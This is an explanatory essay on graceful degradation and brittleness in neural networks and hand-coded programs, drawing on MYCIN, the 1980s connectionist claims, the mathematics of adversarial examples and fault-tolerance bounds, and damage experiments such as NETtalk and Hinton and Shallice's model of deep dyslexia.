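# Graceful degradation and brittleness in neural networks and hand-coded programs

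## What graceful degradation and brittleness mean, and what was promised

A system degrades gracefully if its performance falls gradually as damage or noise increases or its inputs become less familiar. It is brittle if a small change in the system or its input causes a large loss of performance. Engineers use both terms for all kinds of machines. In artificial intelligence, the terms belong to a long argument about how to build capable programs. Programmers can write a program's rules themselves, which gives a hand-coded system, or fit the numerical parameters of a general-purpose program to data, which gives a learned system. The learned systems in this argument are mainly neural networks.

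In the 1980s, advocates of neural networks argued that their systems would lose performance gradually under conditions that made a rule-based program fail completely. Researchers have since found that a trained network can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice, and can lose much of its accuracy when the conditions of use differ from those of training. It is therefore unclear whether neural networks are less brittle than hand-coded programs, more brittle, or just as brittle in ways that are harder to see.

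### Rules and weights

A rule-based program stores its knowledge as explicit conditional instructions. Most expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field, were rule-based. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes how MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, worked. Each MYCIN rule has a pattern and an action. The program compares the pattern with the facts in its database. If they match, it fills in the pattern's variables and carries out the action; otherwise, it tries another rule. This cycle produces all of its questions to the physician and all of its recommendations.

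Within its intended scope, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. McCarthy gives an example of a failure just outside that scope. If a user tells MYCIN that the patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that, because MYCIN's advice omits treatment for the diarrhoea. MYCIN's rules can refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, among other things, but not to illness or death.

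When a physician typed in *Legionella*, the cause of Legionnaires' disease, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", because scientists came to understand that bacterium only after the program's builders had finished. This is a loud failure, which produces a crash or an error message. The cholera advice is a silent failure, a wrong output that looks normal. MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, failed in both ways, so we can't assume that hand-coded programs fail loudly and networks silently.

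Instead of a list of rules, a neural network has many simple units joined by connections, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Connectionism* explains. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. A unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the connection's weight, adds up the products, and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that squeezes it between 0 and 1. In symbols, the activation of unit *j* is *a_j* = *f*(Σ *w_ij* *a_i*), where *w_ij* is the weight from unit *i* to unit *j*. Input units take in the data, output units give the answer, and hidden units lie between them.

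Training finds the weights. In backpropagation, the most widely used method, the weights start at random values. The training program runs the network on an example, compares its output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that brings the two closer. After many repetitions, the network may give good answers on examples that were not used in training. NETtalk, a network from 1987, learned to pronounce English from a large set of text examples, each paired with its pronunciation.

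In a local representation, a network's designer reserves one unit for each item, so that a single unit stands for "rose". In a distributed representation, the network stores each item as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Much of the early confidence in networks rested on distributed representation, because a network that used it could lose any single unit without failing.

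### Four kinds of stress

The word "robust" covers several abilities. Davis, in *Robustness and Transparency in Intelligent Systems*, a 1980s symposium chapter about automating a space station, calls a system robust to the degree that it can deal with unanticipated events. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, use "robust" for a system that operates correctly despite errors in its inputs, and complain that people confuse this with tolerance of broken hardware. A system can have one of these abilities and lack the others, so at least four kinds of stress need separate treatment.

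Damage changes the system's own parts but not its input. In a neural network, a unit may stop working, a connection may be cut, or a weight may have the wrong value. In a hand-coded program, a rule may be missing or an instruction may be corrupted.

Random noise and gaps damage parts of the input by chance but leave the system itself intact. Examples include static on a telephone line, a smudged letter, and a blank field on a form.

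Conditions are unfamiliar when they differ from those that the programmers foresaw or the training examples covered, even if every sensor works and every reading is accurate. In a learned system this is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train the system and the data it receives in use. One cause of trouble under distribution shift is the shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions that matter. A network that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them will do well when the cows are on grass but fail when one is on a beach.

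An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Let *x* be an input, δ a change to it, and ε a limit on the size of δ. A test with random perturbations draws δ by chance from the changes within ε and measures how often the system answers *x* + δ correctly. A worst-case test searches the same changes for the most harmful one. Performance in the worst case can never exceed the average over random draws, and it can be far lower. Good results against noise are therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack. If one permitted change in a million makes a system fail, a thousand random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an opponent who knows how to find it will succeed every time.

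### Graceful degradation and fault tolerance

Writers on damaged networks also often conflate fault tolerance with graceful degradation, which Kulakov and colleagues distinguish. A fault-tolerant system still meets its specification after some of its internal parts have failed. A gracefully degrading system may fall short of its specification at the first fault, as long as the loss grows gradually with the damage.

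A system can degrade gracefully without being fault tolerant, and the reverse. A panel of a hundred lamps dims by one per cent each time a lamp burns out, so it degrades gracefully, but if the specification demands full brightness it tolerates no faults. A website with one standby server keeps running after the first server failure but goes down after the second. Kulakov and colleagues warn that a neural network can also perform adequately up to some threshold number of faults and then drop abruptly, perhaps to total failure. An experimenter who inflicts only a little damage cannot tell such a network from one that would decline smoothly.

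The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. Kulakov and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish faults during learning from faults after it. A network damaged while it is still learning can spread its information more evenly over its connections, which helps it withstand later damage. Once its weights stop changing, a network has only whatever protection training happened to give it.

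### The promise of the 1980s

The best-known statement of the promise comes from McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986), in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of a book that did much to revive research on neural networks. They wanted to explain why people easily do things that computers of the time did badly, such as recognising objects in natural scenes and retrieving a memory from a vague description. They argued that such tasks require weighing many imperfect clues at once, and that networks of simple units are well suited to this.

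One of their examples is a memory of 27 members of two fictional gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each person has one unit, connected to units for the person's name, gang, age, education, marital status and occupation. To look someone up, the user activates the units for the properties already known. Activating "Shark" and "in his 20s" sends activation to the units of everyone with either property, and these units compete. Ken is the only person with both, so his unit becomes the most active and then activates the units for his name and other properties.

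McClelland and colleagues compared this with the usual way to program such a search, an index listing the records that have each property. An index works well when the query contains no mistakes, but a single wrong detail excludes the right record, and the available ways of recovering tend to multiply the number of combinations the program has to check. In the network, a wrong detail only weakens the activation of the right person, who is still retrieved as long as the rest of the query fits them better than anyone else. The retrieval process itself tolerates errors, so nobody has to write a separate recovery procedure.

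According to the chapter, errors in a query are harmless "unless they make the probe point to the wrong memory". Random errors may seldom do this if the stored items differ in enough respects, but an opponent who chooses the errors can aim for it. When a query does point to the wrong person, the network retrieves that person's name and properties as usual, whereas an index would often have returned nothing. The network gives no sign of the mistake, because it retrieves the wrong person through the same mechanism that lets it tolerate small errors.

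The gang memory cannot support the other half of the promise, graceful degradation under damage, because it uses a local representation. Deleting Ken's unit would cut the only link between his properties and his name. To study damage, McClelland and colleagues used a pattern associator, a very small network that stores its associations across all of its connections. They concluded that its performance degrades gracefully "both under degraded input and under damage". This was a qualitative observation, and they gave no curve of performance against the number of lost units.

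The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists graceful degradation among the strengths of neural networks: noisy input or the destruction of units makes their responses somewhat less accurate, whereas noise and loss of circuitry in classical computers typically cause "catastrophic failure". The comparison is uneven because researchers have mostly simulated neural networks on ordinary computers, and a simulated network stops when the computer's processor stops. A network that tolerates the loss of units can tolerate the loss of hardware in the same way only if its units are separate physical parts.

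Waltz (1987), in *Connectionist Models*, extended the promise to unfamiliar cases and made the sharpest criticism of rule-based programs. Waltz, who worked at the parallel-computer company Thinking Machines, was writing about programs that process language. Waltz argued that no manageable set of rules can list all the conditions for a decision about language, because the right context can make even a very rare reading of a sentence seem natural. A programmer can always add rules for the exceptions, but the rules and their conditions multiply without limit. A network avoids this problem by adding up all the available evidence and settling on the nearest match. Waltz called systems based on logic and exact matching "inevitably brittle" because they fail completely in situations even slightly outside their rules, and saw no way to fix this.

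"Inevitably" is too strong if it is meant to cover everything that people program by hand. Waltz's argument is about exact matching, but a programmer can also write code that looks for the nearest stored case. Many networks of the time were also built by hand, as Waltz acknowledged. Exact matching doesn't explain the cholera case either. MYCIN accepted the organism and recommended a drug that would kill it, but had no information that the patient might die first. A nearest-match program with the same gap could have given the same advice.

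Builders of rule-based systems acknowledged the problem. McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognise their own limitations. Davis observed that their performance can fall sharply with small variations in a problem, since a rule that records what experts conclude but not why gives the program no way to handle a case that almost fits. The proposed remedies differed, though both kept the explicit knowledge and added more of it. Davis wanted programs to reason from causal models of how a device works, as an engineer does when a machine fails in a new way. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) defined brittleness as failure on problems that a program's builders did not foresee, and set out to spend a decade entering a large store of everyday facts and rules of thumb for programs to fall back on.

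### The cost that Waltz saw

Waltz was an advocate, but he thought it premature to generalise from the networks of 1987, which had either learned small numbers of items or were toy systems. His paper also includes a warning that has held up better than most of the enthusiasm around it. Except in very simple cases, nobody can tell by inspecting a system with distributed representations whether its knowledge is complete, so the only way to test it is to try it on examples.

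Fault tolerance makes debugging harder. Suppose a language system has separate modules for grammar, meaning and topic that all influence which sense of a word it chooses. If the grammar module is seriously defective, the other two will usually outweigh it, and the system will pass most tests. The defect shows only in marginal cases, where the other modules don't clearly favor one sense and the faulty module determines the choice. Performance in those cases can be much worse than it should be, and the tester has few clues to the cause. Waltz judged debugging a system whose modules mask one another's errors to be "quite intractable". A missing rule in a rule-based program is easier to notice, because the program fails each time a case needs that rule.

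The same paper contains one of the clearest early statements that networks degrade gracefully on new cases, but Waltz also admitted in it that they gave no sign when a case was new, so they could fail silently. Associative memories, which store past episodes and look up the closest, can detect when a new event does not correspond well to anything in store. Waltz wrote that they can therefore "know that they don't know", "unlike connectionist models".

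### Why forecasters cared

By 2000 the argument had moved from laboratories to predictions about the future of computing. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in the Edge essay *One Half a Manifesto* that faster processors would not bring a matching advance in machine ability, because "software breaks before it bends" and large programs accumulate incompatible parts. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected computers to reach human-level intelligence, replied on Edge in 2001 with *One Half an Argument*. He argued that self-organizing methods such as neural networks let a system grow more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. He also denied that complex software must be brittle, citing the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care. This second reply weakens the first, because if careful engineers can make hand-coded software that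 reliable, writing explicit rules does not by itself make a program brittle. Neither writer compared failure rates for learned and hand-coded systems doing the same job. Lanier later proposed that the parts of a program should recognise one another by pattern classification instead of following exact protocols. Lewis (2018), in *Phenotropic Programming*, found only scattered attempts to build on the idea.

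### Three measures of a failure

Comparing a network with a rule-based program requires measures that apply to both. One is the performance lost under stress, *P*(0) − *P*(*s*), where *P*(*s*) is performance under a stress of size *s*. How the loss grows with *s* matters as much as how large it is, because a steady decline and a sudden drop can end at the same performance. Another measure is the smallest *s* at which the loss exceeds what users can accept. This threshold depends heavily on whether the stress is random or chosen by an adversary. It is also hard to compare across systems, because deleting a tenth of a network's units and deleting a tenth of a program's rules are not obviously equal amounts of damage.

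The remaining measure is how soon anyone notices the failure. MYCIN's two failures are nearly equal in loss and stress, since in each case the name of a single bacterium was enough to leave the physician without usable advice. But anyone who reads "unrecognized response" can see the problem at once, while only a reader who already knows how to treat cholera would notice the problem with the cholera recommendation.

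Noticing a fault depends on people as well as on signals. Davis recounts that acidity meters on the fuel cells gave high readings before the second space shuttle flight, and controllers treated them as a familiar, unexplained anomaly. Almost five hours after launch, they had to shut one cell down. A particle had blocked a nozzle and flooded the cell with water, and analysis after the mission found that the meter had been working correctly.

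The closest thing a learned system has to such a meter is often the confidence it gives with each answer. How useful that is depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. If a network is right on only 60 per cent of the answers it gives with 99 per cent confidence, a user who double-checks only the doubtful cases will miss most of its errors.

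## What distributed representation guarantees in theory

McClelland and colleagues illustrated resistance to damage with a pattern associator small enough to check by hand. It has four input units and four output units, and every input connects to every output. A pattern over the inputs represents the sight of an object, such as a rose, and a pattern over the outputs represents its smell. No single unit represents the rose. Each activation is +1 or −1. The weight between an input and an output is +0.25 if the two have the same sign in the rose's patterns, and −0.25 if they have opposite signs.

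When the inputs represent the sight of the rose, each of the four moves every output by 0.25 in the right direction, so together they bring each output to +1 or −1. Deleting one, two or three inputs reduces the strength of every output to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, but the signs stay correct. An input with the wrong sign does twice as much harm as a missing one, because it subtracts 0.25 instead of adding it. One such error leaves the outputs at a strength of 0.5, and two leave them at zero.

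The strength of the output declines gradually here. If the next stage of a system keeps only the output's sign, the user sees a correct answer until the evidence for it runs out. Accuracy then declines gradually only over many cases, because the cases with the least evidence to spare fail first.

The associator tolerates damage because it stores fewer patterns than it can hold. McClelland and colleagues stored the association between the sight and smell of a steak in the same connections by adding its weights to the rose's. This works because the sights of the two objects are uncorrelated patterns. They agree on two inputs and disagree on the other two, so the steak's weights contribute nothing in total when the rose appears. If an input is missing, the steak's contributions no longer cancel, and some outputs fall to 0.5 while others stay at 1. Four inputs allow at most four mutually uncorrelated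 patterns. In a network that stores all four, an output can depend entirely on one input, and deleting that input leaves the output at zero.

### Requiring every condition

By contrast, a rule that requires all of its conditions fails if even one is not met. Suppose a rule has *k* conditions that should all hold in a given case, but errors in the data leave each one satisfied with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The rule fires with probability 0.99^*k*, which is 90 per cent for *k* = 10 and 37 per cent for *k* = 100. When it does not fire, it produces nothing. A weighted sum of the same 100 conditions would lose about 1 per cent of its strength on average.

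But a programmer does not have to require every condition. Under the same assumptions, a rule that fires when at least 95 of the 100 conditions hold will fire more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Like the associator, this explicit, hand-coded rule tolerates errors because it adds up the evidence instead of requiring all of it. However, a single failed condition can no longer block the conclusion, and an X-ray machine should not switch on when only 95 of its 100 safety conditions hold. A designer can let one condition block the conclusion by giving it an enormous weight, but the system then depends on that condition again.

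### Objections from the defenders of rules

Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar point about rules in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), an attack on connectionism, here the view that networks of simple units are the right model of the mind. They argued that a rule can become active to the degree that its conditions are close to being met, and that several active rules can combine their effects. They noted that practical expert systems already used probabilities to decide which rule to apply.

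Rules like these get their tolerance in the same way as networks, by weighing partial evidence. Waltz's criticism of exact matching therefore still stands.

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered resistance to damage "so obviously a matter of implementation" that it hardly belonged in a theory of cognition. They argued that distributing a representation over many units protects it only if the units are separate physical parts, and that a conventional symbol-processing machine can also spread each symbol over a wide area, for example in optical storage. They added that a system that survives local damage may still be vulnerable to other physical disturbances.

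They were right about all of this, but they could set implementation aside because their subject was the architecture of the mind, while an engineer who wants a machine to keep working has to consider it. The two kinds of protection also fail differently. A memory that keeps three copies of each symbol and returns the majority answer is still perfect after one copy fails but may be wrong after two fail, whereas the associator weakens from the first deletion onwards.

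Fodor and Pylyshyn also denied that the networks of their day degraded gracefully, calling them "every bit as graceless in their modes of failure" as rule-based models. They gave no measurements and cited only one example, in a parenthesis. It was a 1986 model by McClelland and Kawamoto that, they wrote, failed "quite unnaturally" on incomplete information. One example cannot support a claim about networks in general, but if they described it correctly, it does refute the claim that every network degrades gracefully. They allowed that brittleness might be a real limit of the rule-based models then available, but suggested that those models might just have had too few fallback methods.

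*Some Myths of Connectionism* (Berkeley, 1997) argued that even a long record of failures by rule-based programs would not prove that all such programs must be brittle, because someone might still build a better one. Berkeley's example was the truth maintenance system, a type of program that records the grounds for its conclusions and can reason effectively from incomplete information. Berkeley made the same objection to claims about resistance to damage, and added that an advantage in one property does not make a system better overall.

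This argument is sound, but it applies equally to neural networks, since someone may also build a network that no adversarial example can fool. Systems that might someday exist therefore can't show which approach is better. It is more useful to compare how much error each design tolerates before anyone adds special machinery to handle errors.

### Soft constraints

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, treated each connection in a network as a soft constraint. A positive connection from unit *a* to unit *b* means that if *a* is active, *b* should be active too, and the size of the weight determines how strong the constraint is. Unlike a hard rule, which has consequences whatever other rules exist, a soft constraint has none by itself, because the others can always outweigh it. The network settles into the state that best satisfies all the constraints together, as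 measured by a quantity called harmony.

Smolensky's example is a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. One set of units represents whether the current, the voltages and the resistances have gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each unit in a second set represents a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. Knowledge of Ohm's law, which relates current, voltage and resistance, is spread across many units in the second set rather than held in a single unit. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time to settle, the network provably reaches the right answer, as it would if the laws had been programmed into it.

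The network differs from a logical program when the question is inconsistent or incomplete. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a program that reasons by strict deduction from inconsistent facts can conclude anything. With too few facts, it may conclude nothing. In both cases, the network satisfies as many constraints as possible, even if it has to violate Ohm's law. Its answers also get gradually worse as it gets less time to settle. Smolensky emphasised that these properties come "for free".

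The example concerns poorly posed questions and limited time, not damage. It also provides no evidence about learning, because the designers put in the model's knowledge. The tolerance has a drawback, which follows from Smolensky's description. If the facts are inconsistent, the best state the network can reach has less harmony than a lawful one, so a user who could read the harmony would have some warning. If the facts are insufficient, several states have full harmony and the network settles into one of them, so its answer looks the same as a justified one even though others fit the question equally well.

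### Ten thousand weak cues

The associator combines four inputs, but a network that recognises photographs combines many thousands, most of them nearly uninformative on their own. To see how this affects the guarantee, consider a unit that averages 10,000 cues. Each cue is +1 if it favours the right answer and −1 if it opposes it, and the unit answers correctly when the average is above zero. If 5,200 cues favour the right answer and 4,800 oppose it, the average is 400/10,000 = 0.04, so the unit answers correctly by a narrow margin.

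Adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every cue will practically never change the answer, even though the noise is half as large as the cues and more than ten times as large as the margin. Most of the noise cancels when the cues are averaged. The standard deviation of an average of *n* independent errors is that of a single error divided by √*n*, which here is 0.5/100 = 0.005, or one eighth of the margin.

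Random damage also does little, so this is an almost ideal case of graceful degradation. If a random half of the cues disappear and count as zero, the average falls to about 0.02, give or take 0.005, and the unit is wrong about once in 30,000 trials. Even if nine tenths of the cues disappear, it is right about nine times in ten.

This result requires the evidence to be spread evenly. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) shows this by comparing two extreme designs in which each of *n* neurons fails independently with a small probability *p*. If the output is the average of *n* equal neurons, the expected loss is *p* and the variance of the error is about *p*/*n*, which shrinks as the network grows. If the output depends on only one neuron, the expected loss is still *p*, but the variance stays at about *p*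 regardless of network size. With *p* = 0.001, a large network of the first design loses close to 0.1 per cent of its output nearly every time, while the second design usually loses nothing but loses everything one time in a thousand.

The 10,000-cue unit does much worse when someone chooses the changes than when they are random. Suppose every cue shifts by 0.05 against the right answer, which is a tenth of the size of the noise. Because the shifts all point the same way, none of them cancel, and the average moves from 0.04 to −0.01, which flips the answer. Removing 401 of the favourable cues also flips it, since that leaves 4,799 in favour and 4,800 against, although the unit would almost always still give the right answer after losing 5,000 cues at random.

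Errors can also push in the same direction without an opponent. For noise of standard deviation *σ* with a correlation of *ρ* between any two cues, the standard deviation of the average is *σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). A correlation of 0.01 raises it from 0.005 to about 0.05, which is more than the margin and makes the unit wrong about a fifth of the time. Adding more cues would hardly help, because the shared part of the noise never averages out. Pixels from one camera share errors whenever the light changes or the lens is dirty, so a test with independent noise on each pixel can be much easier than ordinary use.

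The four-input associator lacks this weakness because its cues all agree. With only the rose stored, every input contributes 0.25 towards the correct value of each output, which gives a margin of 1. Shifting every input by 0.05 in the harmful direction leaves the outputs at 0.95. Deleting inputs cannot reverse an output either, because none of the contributions oppose it. A unit with 10,000 cues would be just as safe if they all agreed, because an opponent would have to shift each cue by more than 1, which amounts to reversing it. The weakness arises when a unit has many cues and the evidence from them is nearly balanced, so the four-input example could not have revealed it.

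### How the gap grows with the number of inputs

In the example, a uniform shift changes the answer once it exceeds 0.04 per cue. Independent noise has a substantial chance of changing the answer only when its standard deviation approaches 4 per cue, which is 100 times as large. The factor of 100 is the square root of the number of cues.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why networks misclassify images after changes that people can't see. Suppose a unit computes the weighted sum Σ *w_i* *x_i* of *n* inputs, and the average absolute value of its weights is *m*. An opponent who can change each input by at most ε raises the sum most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. This raises the sum by ε*mn*. Random changes of +ε or −ε have an expected effect of zero.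 If the weights are equal in size, random changes typically move the sum by about ε*m*√*n*, so the opponent moves it √*n* times as far. The gap is smaller if the weights are unequal.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is about 388. An opponent who changes every number by one brightness level can therefore affect a unit with equal weights as much as random noise that changes each number by almost 400 levels, which is more than the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image.

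Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the flaw is not peculiar to deep networks, since simple linear classifiers have it too. A scoring formula with thousands of small terms would also have it, even if a person chose every weight. The argument does not imply that the flaw is inevitable. A network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training example, which a single weighted sum cannot do, but standard training does not require the network to learn such a function. Other researchers attribute the flaw more to the features that networks learn from their data.

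The square-root rule needs a more general argument for networks with hidden layers, because they do not compute a single weighted sum. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) gave a geometric one in *Robustness of classifiers*. A classifier's answer changes at its decision boundary, a surface in the space of possible inputs. The shortest change that takes a given input to this boundary has length *r*. In a space of *d* dimensions, only about 1/√*d* of a random change's length lies along any one direction, including the direction straight to the boundary. A random change must therefore be about √*d* times as long as *r* to reach the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the rule also holds for curved boundaries that are nearly flat on the relevant scale.

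Their result also covers an opponent who can choose the most harmful change only within a random subspace of *m* dimensions. The change must then have a length of about √(*d*/*m*) times *r*. Control over 1 per cent of the dimensions reduces this length to 10*r*, so a mostly random change may still be too small to notice in an image. Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, for values of *m* from *d* down to *d*/100, and the average ratios were within 10 per cent of the prediction.

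Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how often random testing would find the weakness. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance *r* from an input with *n* dimensions. A tester picks points uniformly at random from a ball of radius *s* around the input. The probability that a given point lies across the boundary is at most ½(1 − *r*²/*s*²)^(*n*/2), which falls exponentially as *n* grows. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 dimensions, at most about one point in ten million will change the answer, even if *s* is ten times *r*.

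Real networks proved less resistant to large noise than this formula suggests. Sutton and colleagues trained networks on images of that size and tried 2,000 random changes on each image they had already attacked successfully. With changes up to ten times the length of the smallest successful attack, at least one of the 2,000 altered the answer for about 41 per cent of the images, whereas the formula allows about one image in 5,000. Either the boundaries are not flat over such distances or the attacks had not found the smallest change that works. With changes up to twice the length, the figure was below 0.2 per cent, so random changes were still less effective than chosen ones of similar size.

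A highly accurate classifier can still be fooled by small, well-chosen changes to its inputs. In one theoretical model that Sutton and colleagues analysed, two classes of data fill two balls of radius 1, and a flat boundary runs midway between their centres. Suppose the centres are only 0.1 apart and the data are spread evenly through each ball. In two or three dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely and the classifier would be nearly useless. In 10,000 dimensions, however, almost all of a ball's volume lies very close to any given plane through its centre, so nearly every point is on the correct side of the boundary, about 0.05 away from it. The researchers' formulas then give an error rate below two in a million. Yet a well-chosen change of length 0.1 can make the classifier misclassify almost any point, while random changes of up to that length do so at most about three times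 in 100,000.

The difference between random and chosen changes disappears if the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Random changes then cause errors at a rate that does not fall with dimension, so testing with noise would soon show that the classifier is fragile. If the distance is somewhat larger, the classifier passes the noise test, but an opponent can still cross the boundary with a small change.

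### How many units a network can lose

The same arithmetic applies to damage inside a network. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) calculated how many neurons a network can lose and still meet its specification without retraining. In the simplest case, the network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of a single layer of neurons, each between 0 and 1. Let *e* be the largest error the specification permits, *e*′ the largest error the intact network makes, and *w*_max the largest absolute weight between a neuron and the output. Losing one neuron changes the output by at most *w*_max, so the network tolerates the failure of any *f* neurons if *f* ≤ (*e* − *e*′)/*w*_max.

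If the specification permits an error of 0.1, the intact network's error never exceeds 0.04, and the largest weight is 0.01, the network can lose any six neurons. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui proved that no higher limit is safe in every case. In the worst case, the neurons with the largest weights fail on an input that had driven them all close to 1, and their loss adds to an error that was already near the intact network's maximum. The same calculation gives the 10,000-cue unit a limit of 400 deletions, because its margin is 0.04 and each cue has a weight of 0.0001. The 401st well-chosen deletion flips the answer.

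The bound assumes spare capacity, the difference between *e* and *e*′. A network with the minimum number of neurons for its required accuracy cannot lose any of them, because otherwise a smaller network would have been enough. Designers rarely know the minimum and usually build larger networks than they need. The number of neurons does not appear in the formula, so extra neurons increase the tolerance only if they make the intact network more accurate or allow its largest weight to be smaller.

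In a network with several layers, the error from an early failure can grow at each later layer, by a factor of as much as *KNw*. Here *N* is the number of working neurons in that layer, *w* is the largest weight leading into it, and *K* is the steepest slope of the function that its neurons apply to their summed inputs. For the standard S-shaped function, *K* is 0.25. With 100 neurons in each layer and a largest weight of 0.1, the factor is 2.5, so one failure in the first of five layers can do as much harm as 39 failures in the last. A neuron that sends wrong values can be worse than a dead one. If there is no limit on how large those values can be, no network tolerates even one such neuron.

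An engineer cannot replace this kind of calculation with exhaustive testing. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a satellite carrying a chip with 150 physical neurons, 50 of which may be lost to radiation over ten years. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ possible sets of 50, and a complete test would have to try each set on every possible input.

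Random failures usually do far less harm than the worst case. El Mhamdi and colleagues estimated the average harm by replacing the largest weights in the formula with average ones. They found that networks with small, evenly distributed weights withstand failures best. The 2019 analysis of random failures relies on a related condition, that neighbouring neurons in a layer compute similar things, so that losing any one of them matters little. Ordinary training does not ensure that a network meets either condition.

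## Experiments that damage the network itself

Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network will tolerate damage, so researchers have had to damage trained networks and measure how well they still perform.

### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, reported an early test of this kind on a realistic task. Their network, NETtalk, takes in seven letters at a time and gives the speech sound of the middle one. It has 203 input units (29 for each letter position), 80 hidden units and 26 output units. Most of the output units represent features of speech, such as whether a sound is voiced. They trained the network on 1,024 words spoken by a child in first grade. After 50 passes through these words, it got 95 per cent of the sounds right, and 78 per cent on 439 further words from the same child.

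Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged a trained network by adding a random number to every weight. Numbers spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 had little effect on performance. These changed each weight by 0.25 on average, while the average size of the weights was only 0.8. Larger random changes reduced performance gradually. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that each weight needs only about 4 bits of precision, enough to distinguish 16 values.

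Averaging probably explains part of this tolerance. About 20 per cent of the hidden units are highly active for any given letter, so each output unit adds up about 16 large contributions. Independent errors in the weights partly cancel in that sum.

In another test, the random numbers ranged from −1.2 to 1.2, so many of the changes were larger than the average weight. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg retrained this network, it improved much faster than the original network had from the same level of performance. The damaged weights evidently still held much of what the network had learned, even though its accuracy had fallen.

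Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that "no single link or processing unit is essential". Their test does not establish this, because it changed all the weights a little instead of removing units one at a time. They also did not damage a hand-coded system for comparison, although they had one in DECtalk, the commercial speech synthesiser they used to play NETtalk's output aloud. DECtalk looks up common and irregular words in a table and pronounces the rest by rule. If one table entry disappeared, DECtalk would presumably pronounce that word by rule and all the others as before, so a hand-coded program can also degrade gradually under some kinds of damage.

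### Wrong words with related meanings

An accuracy score counts all errors equally, even though some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others. In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice studied these differences by damaging a network that read 40 short words and produced their meanings. They wanted to explain deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people with brain damage misread words as others with related meanings. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) describes their work as one of the earliest uses of a damaged network to model a neurological disorder.

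The network had 28 input units for letters, 40 intermediate units, and 68 output units for features of meaning, such as being found on farms. Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units over several steps, moving a roughly correct pattern towards the exact meaning of the nearest known word. Hinton and Shallice removed units or connections at random, or added noise to the weights. They then compared the network's output with the meanings of all 40 words. If one word matched closely, and clearly better than any other, they counted it as the network's response. Otherwise they recorded no response.

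Reading "cat" as "cot" is an error of form, reading it as "dog" is an error of meaning, and reading it as "rat" is both. At every location tested except one, damage produced all three types of error more often than expected by chance. The errors were graceful in that the wrong answers tended to be related to the right ones.

Some information about the right answer survived even when the damaged network gave no response. After Hinton and Shallice cut every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network still read 40 per cent of the words correctly. In 91.7 per cent of the trials with no response, its output was closer to the right category of meaning than to any other, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Damage near the input did more harm. Cutting only 30 per cent of the connections from the letter units reduced correct readings to 35.3 per cent, and the output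 was closest to the right category in only 48.3 per cent of the trials with no response.

The clean-up process explains why the errors took this form. Each known meaning attracts a range of similar patterns, and damage shifts the boundaries between these ranges. The rough pattern that "cat" produces can then fall within the range for "cot", and the network completes the wrong meaning just as it would have completed the right one. A related wrong word is harder to notice than nonsense. Hinton and Shallice could identify trials with no response only because they checked the output against a list of valid meanings outside the network.

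*Representation, Learning, Generalization and Damage in Neural Network Models of Reading Aloud* (Bullinaria, 1994) reports a similar pattern in networks modelled on NETtalk. The damaged networks showed symptoms like those of surface dyslexia, in which people pronounce irregular words as if they followed the usual rules. These errors sound like plausible English words, so a listener who did not know the right pronunciation might not notice them.

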